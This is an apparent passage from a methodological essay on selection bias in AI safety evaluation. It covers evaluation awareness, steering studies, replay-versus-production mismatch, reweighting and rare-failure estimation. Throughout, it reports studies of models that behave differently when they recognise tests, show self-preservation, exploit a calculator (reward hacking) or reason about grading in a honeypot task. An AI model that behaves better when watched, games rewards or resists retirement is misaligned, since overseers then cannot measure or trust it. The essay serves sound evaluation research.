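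Other researchers edit the model's reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on behaviour mixed. It cites Schoen and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning about being evaluated made covert actions less common, and Aranguri and Bloom (2026), who found that it raised refusal rates in one model, Kimi K2.5. But Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted such reasoning into several open models and found little effect on the models' test results.

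These experiments can themselves suffer from selection bias. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) took reasoning that contained a sentence about being tested and had the model continue it from just after or just before that sentence. When the sentence was cut, 69% of continuations in the safety cases mentioned testing again, so the study also compared only the continuations that didn't mention it. In that comparison, keeping a sentence about a safety test raised refusals by 3.94 percentage points (p = 0.0009), while keeping one about a capabilities test raised them by 0.77 points, which was not statistically significant.

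As the study acknowledges, this filter selects cases by what the model wrote after the edit. If some requests look more like tests and also draw more refusals, the graph contains a collider:

sentence kept → later mention of testing ← test-like request → refusal

Without the filter, the model refused 74.6% of the time when the safety sentence was kept and 73.5% when it was cut. This 1.1-point difference probably understates the sentence's effect, because most of the continuations without it still went on to mention testing. The filtered figure may overstate the effect, but the effect looks small either way.

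Researchers have found larger effects by steering, which means adding or removing a pattern in the model's internal activations as it writes. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, steered open models towards and away from test awareness and counted how often they carried out harmful tasks. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did the same but measured self-preservation instead.

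| Model and behaviour | No steering | Away from awareness | Towards awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, harmful tasks carried out | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3, harmful tasks carried out | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, self-preservation | 56.7% | Nearly unchanged | 39.9% |

Qwen3's harmful behaviour doubled when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, which fits the usual worry that tests make models look safer than they are. QwQ's harmful behaviour fell, possibly because a harmful request seems less serious when nothing real is at stake. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a test makes a model look safer, or apply a standard correction.

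The effect may also depend on the behaviour. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release to suppress its awareness of being tested, the model sometimes gave more misaligned responses. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of outside notes on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that similar steering made that model more cooperative with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

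A serious weakness of steering is that the pattern researchers remove may do more than one thing. Feng and colleagues showed this by holding 5,000 of a model's neurons (internal units) at their average values. Before the change, between 12.6% and 51.8% of replies, depending on the model and test, expressed awareness of being tested in writing. Afterwards, at most 1.4% did. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

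In QwQ, refusals also fell, but the loss of written awareness of being tested explained only 4–10% of the decrease. Many of the chosen neurons also directly made the model more likely to refuse. When the researchers preserved this effect, about half of the lost refusals returned while written awareness stayed low. At least some of the change that other studies attribute to awareness may come from steering the refusal mechanism.

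Removing mentions of testing from a model's reasoning does not reliably remove the effect of the test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use type hints, which are labels for kinds of data, more often in tests than in deployment. They then regenerated the reasoning until no detectable mention of testing remained. The gap between the two settings was still 7.0% in one model and 65.3% in another. Because this behaviour was trained in, the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary models, but the result shows that a model can behave differently in tests even when its chain of thought contains no detectable mention of them.

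A good result is harder to interpret when the model may have known it was being tested. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a hacking problem, which a model solves by finding a "flag", and put an extra flag in the surrounding test software as bait. Astra never tried to take the bait, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried most of the time. The forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the scenario was easy to recognise and that Astra reasoned about grading in at least half of the runs. But if Astra also left the bait alone in the other runs, test awareness can't explain the whole result unless Astra recognised the test in those runs without mentioning it in its reasoning. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

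### When the replay differs from the product

A model can behave differently in a test without recognising it, because the software around it is different. Williams and colleagues measured how much this contributed to their errors for GPT-5.4. They had made the forecast by having GPT-5.4 continue conversations that users had started with GPT-5.2. They also had it continue conversations from its own period in production, and compared both results with the production rate. For each kind of misbehaviour,

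forecast / production rate = C × E,

where C is the replay rate on GPT-5.2's conversations divided by the replay rate on GPT-5.4's, and E is the replay rate on GPT-5.4's conversations divided by the production rate. C captures the change in conversations, since the replay software is the same in both. E captures the difference between the replay and production environments.

For example, if the forecast is 15 per 100,000, the replay of newer conversations gives 10 and the production rate is 20, then C is 1.5 and E is 0.5. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast is only 25% too low even though the replay environment halved the rate.

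For GPT-5.4, the largest forecast errors came mainly from differences between the replay environment and production. If the replay had matched production perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was off by a factor of 21. If the change in conversations contributed at most a factor of 2.5, the environment contributed at least a factor of eight.

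Williams and colleagues suspect that such mismatches arose mainly because they generated the replayed replies with different software from the live product, a problem they say they have since fixed. Evaluation awareness seems a less likely cause, because GPT-5.4's reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 2.2 of every 100,000 production replies, close to the simulation's forecast of 2.7. A test can therefore be unrealistic in ways that the model's reasoning does not mention, which makes environment mismatch a broader problem than evaluation awareness.

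This split covers only one model, and neither C nor E includes any bias from consent. Behaviour in production also changes over time. For the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although OpenAI was also updating the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) during that time.

The mismatch is harder to remove for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. A GPT-5.4-based judge compared real and simulated continuations, and at first it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing,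 when the imitator could consult the original conversation, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. The researchers had tuned the imitator against that kind of judge, so a different judge might still spot the difference.

Tests that ask a model what it would do are at the other extreme. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give the example of asking a model whether it would secretly copy itself to avoid retirement. An agent in that position would have to piece the situation together from emails, chat messages and files, and it could act instead of choosing an answer. They argue that an agent's inputs, possible actions, interactions and internal processing all differ from those of a model answering a questionnaire. They concede that the evidence is preliminary and that it remains unclear how well questionnaires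 predict agents' behaviour.

### Answers that depend on the user

Most tests also leave out what a chatbot already knows about its user. In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and copy back the replies. The researchers sent the same prompts to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the models behind those chats, through a connection with no memory of any user.

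On all nine prompts that asked for recommendations, the model gave more varied answers through real users' accounts than in offline tests. When asked for companies, it recommended Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91% in the offline tests, compared with 35% and 37% for real users. Its answers to two medical questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU also varied more for real users, who received all four possible answers to one of the questions.

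The size of these differences may not be typical, because Wang and colleagues chose knowledge and ethics questions on which the offline answers already varied. The chat products may also differ from the offline connection in their instructions or tools, so the comparison with real users does not isolate the effect of personal context.

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the offline models either earlier conversations from WildChat or an invented user profile, then asked 514 MMLU questions for each of ten simulated users. Scores varied more than in repeated offline runs, and Gemini's were consistently lower than any of its offline scores. The variation was comparable to the 3.7-point gap between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard.

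On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer with earlier conversations added that it had not given in ten offline runs. Some of those new answers would probably have appeared in another ten offline runs. Still, this is enough reason to doubt that a test without personal context measures the failure rate users experience. The study did not measure whether some histories make harmful replies more likely, which is the important question for a safety test.

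### Is a test a different version of the exposure?

Someone who wants to keep these effects within the theory of selection could argue that GPT-5.4 in a test and GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT are two versions of one exposure. Causal inference normally requires a well-defined exposure, so that how a person came to receive it does not matter. A drug given under a nurse's supervision and the same drug taken at home, for example, may count as two versions of a treatment. Evaluators observe the test version of GPT-5.4 and want to know about the version in ChatGPT.

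This clarifies the estimand and suggests a useful experiment in which researchers keep the prompts fixed and randomise the setting. It also shows that the measured difference between two models is still correct if the test setting lowers both failure rates by the same number of percentage points. The comparison is wrong if only one model recognises tests, as in the example of the two models with 2% failure rates.

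The theory of selection also offers a partial correction. For example, a test might have 100 prompts, half of them blatant requests for harmful help and half subtle ones. In deployment, the model would misbehave on 20% of the blatant requests and 4% of the subtle ones, or 12% overall. During testing, it recognises 80% of the blatant requests and 20% of the subtle ones as tests, and never misbehaves on the ones it recognises.

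The measured rate is 3.6%. Dropping the prompts that the model recognised as tests leaves 10 blatant and 40 subtle requests and raises the rate to 7.2%. This is still too low because the filter removed most of the blatant requests. Weighting the two kinds equally again gives the correct rate of 12%. This correction works only if evaluators can tell when the model recognised a test, which is difficult because the model may not say so, and if, within each kind of request, recognition is unrelated to whether the model would otherwise misbehave. If the model recognises every test, no prompts remain to weight.

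Calling the test a version of the exposure also has drawbacks. Every change to the system prompt, the tools or a user's stored history could count as another version, and the label does not help us predict how the model will behave under any of them. The label can also obscure how to fix the problem. If a replay runs on different software, a better sample of prompts will not fix that difference.

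The problem is easier to describe as selection bias when the clue that the model is being tested is in the prompt itself. A model cannot directly observe an evaluator's intentions, so if a student sends exactly the same request for solution.py in the same setting, the model should reply in the same way on average. The test then contains too many exam-like prompts, and evaluators could give them less weight. That argument does not apply when the evaluator adds the clue, for instance by surrounding an ordinary request with an implausible set of company files.

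Some clues that a model is being tested come from the task itself and are hard to remove. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably do not yet do. A model given such work could reasonably suspect a test, and evaluators have no real conversations of that kind to replay.

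## Why cohort adjustments break down for AI evaluations

Researchers have already weighted AI evaluation data much as epidemiologists weighted UK Biobank data. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, and then picked the better one or called it a tie. The researchers recruited similar numbers of people from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics, and post-stratified the results to census data.

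Their statistical model gives each AI model an overall score and an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group, then averages the adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the population. The weights matter because the groups disagreed. An AI model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. A panel with too many young people would have ranked it too high, and weighting by age corrects that. Weighting probably moved models by less than 2.8 places, since it changes only how much each group counts.

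### What the census weights leave out

A census counts every adult once, whether they use a chatbot all day or have never opened one. The failure rate in use is calculated over conversations, so people who use the chatbot more have a larger effect on it.

Knowing who the users are would not reveal what they ask, either. An automated classifier labelled 71.5% of the HUMAINE conversations as information seeking and 2.4% as technical assistance. Participants chose these topics for a paid task that took about 15 minutes. Weighting the conversations by participants' age, ethnicity and politics cannot show what the same people would ask at work.

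The participants are also volunteers from a panel run by Prolific, a company that recruits people for research. The weights treat a 60-year-old panel member as a stand-in for 60-year-olds who would never join an online panel, and census data cannot show whether that is reasonable. Petrova and her co-authors work for Prolific, so they have an interest in concluding that AI evaluation needs panels like this one, though they have released the data for others to check. Their adjustments are also additive, so being over 55 shifts preferences by the same amount for Democrats and Republicans, whereas the census weights for UK Biobank allowed for interactions between traits.

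HUMAINE has a more basic limitation as a study of safety. Participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on "trust, ethics and safety", but in only 10% of comparisons for overall winner. The models may have been equally safe, or safety may seldom come up in a chat about cooking or sport. Petrova and colleagues conclude that open-ended conversations are a poor way to judge safety.

### The target population is private and keeps changing

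To weight prompts as van Alten and colleagues weighted people, an evaluator needs access to the prompts that users send, though not to labelled replies. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) models the mix of prompts in two sets of programming problems, then reweights a language model's results on one set to predict its score on the other. Researchers can read both of those sets, but only developers can read production traffic. An outsider who knows only that 20% of that traffic is agentic can correct for that share, but not for finer differences between prompts.

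Developers have a related problem before a release, because they have traffic only from earlier models and a new model can attract new users and new uses. UK Biobank did not have this problem, since Britain's population did not change in response to the study. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes models, users and tasks as adapting to one another over time. In the earlier agentic example, the model fails 5% of agentic tasks and 0.5% of chats, for an overall rate of 1.4%. If its release raises the agentic share from 20% to 30%, the overall rate rises to 1.85%, but weights that exactly matched the old traffic still give 1.4%.

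*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that natural shifts in users' prompts correlated with worse performance after deployment, but the shifts may not be the cause. Williams and colleagues list several things that could change the mix of conversations, including world events, the season and new third-party tools. Their forecasts held up reasonably well from one GPT-5 model to the next, but they warn against assuming the same after a sudden expansion in what a model can do.

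Weighting also cannot undo a change in behaviour caused by the test itself, and adding more tests may not help much. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, that strategy limits how much all the tests together can reveal.

### Text has too many relevant traits

Schoeler and colleagues built their UK Biobank weights from 14 variables. No comparable list exists for prompts, and small differences in wording can matter a great deal. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to defeat safeguards. They estimated how often other models would answer each version harmfully.

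When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer in an estimated one in about a million attempts. When asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread", it would do so in an estimated 19% of attempts. This is an extreme case, because the second prompt was the worst of 25 rewordings of the first, and estimates so close to zero are imprecise. But an analyst who sorted prompts by topic, intent, length and language would have put both versions in the same group.

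Exchangeability can still hold when prompts within a group are worded differently, if the sample and the target contain the same mixture of wordings within each group. That is implausible when researchers, rather than users, write the test prompts.

Measuring more traits makes exchangeability more plausible but leaves fewer conversations in each group. Twenty yes-or-no traits define 1,048,576 combinations, more than ten times the number of conversations in a sample of 100,000. Analysts can instead compress each conversation into a short list of numbers and estimate the weights with a statistical model, but they then have to assume that the compression kept everything that affects failure.

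A method that combines weights with predictions tolerates more error. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse et al., 2025) presents one for human ratings of AI replies, where the raters may be unrepresentative and may skip sensitive material. A language model imitates raters with particular traits, and its ratings help predict how real people would rate the replies. The estimate is the average prediction across the target population, plus a weighted average of the prediction errors in the sample.

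The same arithmetic works for failure rates. Suppose a prediction model puts the failure rate at 4% for agentic tasks and 0.5% for chats. If 20% of use is agentic, the average prediction is 1.2%. In the sample, agentic tasks fail 5% of the time, one point more than predicted. Weighting that error by 20% adds 0.2 points, which gives the correct 1.4%. If the predictions had been right, the errors would have averaged zero and bad weights would have done no harm. The method therefore works if either the predictions or the weights are right.

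In simulations where Guerdan and colleagues introduced the sampling bias themselves, the method's confidence intervals stayed accurate under stronger bias than existing methods' intervals did. But the method assumes that, on average, people with the same measured traits would give the same text the same ratings in the sample and the target population. If an important trait is missing from the data, both parts of the method can be wrong at once.

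Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve this. Frauen and colleagues separate estimation, which improves with more data, from identifiability, which is whether even unlimited data of that kind could reveal the answer. In their example, an automated judge favours long replies. Without any unbiased human ratings, a million more judgements would only show more precisely how the judge rates replies.

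### Ten agentic conversations in 100,000

Positivity fails in a more visible way. Suppose that 20% of deployment is agentic but a sample of 100,000 conversations includes only 10 agentic ones. Each must count as 0.2/0.0001 = 2,000 conversations, while each chat counts as about 0.8. The effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

100,000² / (10 × 2,000² + 99,990 × 0.8²) ≈ 250.

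This is the same measure as n/(1 + Var(w)), which researchers used for UK Biobank. Weighting reduced the effective sample size to about a third of the actual sample there, compared with a quarter of one percent here.

Even 250 is too high, because the formula considers only the weights and ignores that most failures come from the heavily weighted group. A simple random sample of about 73 conversations would be as precise. If the model fails 5% of agentic tasks, there is a 60% chance that it fails none of the ten, and the weighted estimate is then about 0.4%. If it fails one, the estimate is about 2.4%. No possible result is close to the true rate of 1.4%.

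The table shows how the estimate deteriorates as agentic conversations disappear from the sample.

| Agentic conversations in a sample of 100,000 | Weight of each | Effective sample size | Typical error in the estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.04 points |
| 2,000 | 10 | 37,700 | 0.10 points |
| 200 | 100 | 4,800 | 0.31 points |
| 10 | 2,000 | 250 | 1.4 points |
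| 0 | None exists | 100,000 | 0.9 points, always too low |

In the last row, every remaining conversation has the same weight, so the effective sample size returns to 100,000. The estimate is a very precise 0.5%, which is correct for chats but wrong for deployment. An analyst who checked only the effective sample size would miss the error.

Forecasts of agentic failures based on WildChat were poor, which suggests that real samples have gaps of this kind. An analyst can extrapolate from chats to agentic tasks, but cannot use the sample to check the result.

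### Rare failures make the gaps worse

A failure rate of 5% is high for a released model. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed self-harm content in 3.7 of every 100,000 production replies. At rates this low, most samples contain few failures or none, and one failure in a heavily weighted conversation can dominate the estimate. In the sample with ten agentic conversations, a failure in an agentic conversation adds 2 percentage points to the estimated rate, compared with 0.0008 points for a failure in a chat.

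Finding no failures is hardly more informative. If 100,000 randomly chosen conversations contain no failures, the 95% upper limit on the overall failure rate is about 0.003%. But if only ten of them are agentic, the 95% upper limit for agentic tasks is 26%, which would mean failures in 5.2% of all use.

Kaur, who works at the research arm of a security company, calculated how much a test without failures should change someone's mind. Suppose the failure rate is either p_high or p_low. After n independent prompts with no failures, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by

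[(1 − p_high) / (1 − p_low)]ⁿ.

The result is 0.77 for AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, when the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. A reader who had thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a 44% chance. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, 458 prompts are enough to cut the odds of the higher rate tenfold. A tenfold cut would take about 124,000 prompts if the two rates were GPT-5.4's self-harm rate and half that rate.

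These figures assume that the prompts come from the population of interest. If they don't, the evaluator has to weight them, which reduces the effective number of prompts, and measuring rare failures already requires a very large sample.

### Reweighting replies from an older model

Developers can also try to estimate a new model's quality without running it, using replies from an old model's logs. The new model might also have produced some of these replies. Developers weight each reply by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one.

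In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. They used replies from one Llama model to evaluate four alternatives: an identical copy, a larger model, a version with different instructions, and one designed to be unhelpful. They treated GPT-5's quality scores as the correct answers.

For the three alternatives that differed from the original, the raw weights gave an effective sample size below 1% of the data. The researchers then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size above 80%. With the smoothed weights, the method ranked pairs of models correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, although the researchers had expected smoothing to make it work.

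Their main explanation is poor overlap. Only 19% to 49% of the original model's replies resembled what each of the three would typically write. Smoothing made the weights more equal but could not supply the missing replies, so the effective sample could be large and the answer still wrong, as in the last row of the table. The probabilities were also unreliable. Every weight for the identical copy should have been 1, yet its effective sample size was only 26% before smoothing.

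Having each model write new replies worked much better. With a cheap automated judge calibrated against some of GPT-5's scores, this approach ranked 94% of pairs correctly. It ranked 91% correctly without calibration, so most of the improvement came from generating new replies. OpenAI's deployment simulation also generates new replies. This avoids the overlap problem for replies, but the evaluation still lacks any kinds of prompts that were missing from the old traffic.

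### Choosing the sampling probabilities in advance

A uniform sample of recent traffic doesn't need to be reweighted to represent the population it came from. Williams and colleagues drew on a long period of past traffic, but later analysis suggested that the most recent conversations would have better predicted how the model was used after release.

A large uniform sample can also put an upper bound on how common an unknown problem is. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 production replies and found no new type of misbehaviour. They calculated that they would probably have noticed any type that occurred in at least one in 35,000 replies. The calculation assumes that the audit catches every type that appears ten or more times. The only direct evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it would have caught calculator hacking, which was relatively common.

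For rarer failures, developers can oversample risky conversations and then weight the results to correct for this, as in the earlier example that used an old model's failures. The developers set each conversation's chance of selection, so they know the weights exactly, unlike the researchers who weighted UK Biobank. Among conversations of the same type, selection depends only on chance, so exchangeability holds by design.

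Suppose a developer samples 5,000 agentic conversations and 5,000 chats from traffic that is 20% agentic. Matching the traffic mix requires a weight of 0.4 for each agentic conversation and 1.6 for each chat, and the usual formula then gives an effective sample size of about 7,350. This understates the value of the sample, because the estimated failure rate is as precise as one from about 13,600 randomly chosen conversations. The extra precision comes from oversampling agentic conversations, where failures are more common.

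The method requires the full log and some way to recognise risky conversations in advance. If a failure appears in traffic that the developer sampled at one in 1,000, it counts as 1,000 failures and the estimate becomes very uncertain. Williams and colleagues have not yet tested this kind of sampling in deployment simulation.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Some researchers estimate the risk of rare failures from the probability that a prompt will produce one, even if no failure appears in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this probability for a small set of prompts and extrapolated from the riskiest ones to a much larger set.

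Their method assumes that the probability of a harmful reply follows a regular pattern among the riskiest prompts. Suppose this probability is 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest of 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest of 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the probability would be about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000. The researchers fitted this pattern to the ten riskiest prompts in each test.

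They tried it on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether a danger deserves more attention, but too rough to serve as failure rates.

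The forecast also assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and leave changes in the distribution to later work. Their method therefore accounts for the difference in scale between a test and deployment, but any selection bias in the test prompts would carry over into the forecast.

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful reply to a single prompt with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For example, suppose 100 of 500 replies are harmful, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original model than under the unsafe one. The estimate is (100 × 1/2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that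 rate, 500 replies sampled from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

On the researchers' test sets, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Weighting works here because the researchers can compute both probabilities from the models and can blend the original model into the unsafe one so that every possible reply has some chance of appearing. This requires access to the model's weights.

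The results suggest that a test with one reply per prompt can miss many harmful replies. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most likely reply to each of 313 harmful requests, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. But the requests came from an existing benchmark, and the method does not measure how often users send similar ones. Angell and colleagues suggest modelling ordinary users' prompts as a next step.

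In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) avoid the unknown target distribution by defining their own. Their program uses the vocabulary of a separate language model to turn random numbers into strings of word fragments, which it sends to the model under test. It then searches in stages, using the prompts that have drawn the most extreme replies so far to find others, and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. If each of three stages keeps the top tenth, the final group has a probability of 1 in 1,000.

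The researchers needed as few as 200 prompts to estimate how often a model would produce excessively long replies. The estimates varied substantially with the vocabulary model, and the researchers present them as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". Others can use them to compare models on the same artificial prompts, but they don't measure how often users will encounter the problem.

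### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

When the assumptions fail, evaluators can still report a range. Frauen and colleagues recommend partial identification, which gives worst-case ranges like the one for the reasoning tests, and sensitivity analysis, which shows how the answer changes as an assumption weakens.

In the sample with no agentic conversations, the model failed on 0.5% of chats. If agentic tasks are 20% of use, the overall failure rate must be between 0.4% (if the model never fails them) and 20.4% (if it always does). This range requires no assumption about the failure rate on agentic tasks, but it is too wide to guide most decisions.

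An evaluator could narrow the range of possible overall failure rates by arguing that agentic tasks fail between one and ten times as often as chats. The overall rate would then be between 0.5% and 1.4%. The lower limit holds only if agentic tasks fail at least as often as chats, and the upper limit only if they fail at most ten times as often, so the evaluator needs evidence for both assumptions, perhaps from an earlier model.

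It may be easier to start with the decision and work out what failure rate would change it. If the developer would delay a release at an overall failure rate of 1%, agentic tasks would need to fail at least 3% of the time to cause a delay, six times the rate for chats. Engineers may be able to judge whether that is plausible even if they cannot estimate the actual rate. A small test of agentic tasks could also settle the question. If their true failure rate were 5%, a random sample of 300 would contain about 15 failures, compared with 9 at the 3% threshold.

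### Where ordinary reweighting works

Ordinary reweighting is still useful when evaluators know the target mix, the sample represents every important kind of task well, and a few measured traits explain most of the differences in results. A company that uses a model for its own customer service may meet these conditions. It can use its records of customer requests to test the model on each type of request and weight the results by how common that type is. HUMAINE's age weights are similarly a reasonable correction, because the census provides the age distribution and the panel includes many people in every age group.

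Reweighting old replies can also work when the old and new systems are very similar or the possible outputs are few and short, such as a choice between tools. Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on reweighting unless at least 70% of the logged replies are typical of the new system, and in their experiment only an identical copy of the old system met this threshold.

They also recommend checking a correction against a small sample from the system it is meant to describe. For their automated judge, this means collecting 50 to 200 expensive labels for each new model and testing whether the judge's average error is zero. The unhelpful model failed this check because the judge had overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator who has reweighted a benchmark could similarly compare the result with a few hundred random production conversations. This would expose a large error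 in an average quality score, but it would be much less useful for a failure rate of 1.4%, since 200 conversations would contain only about three failures. It would be almost useless for a rate of 4 in 100,000.
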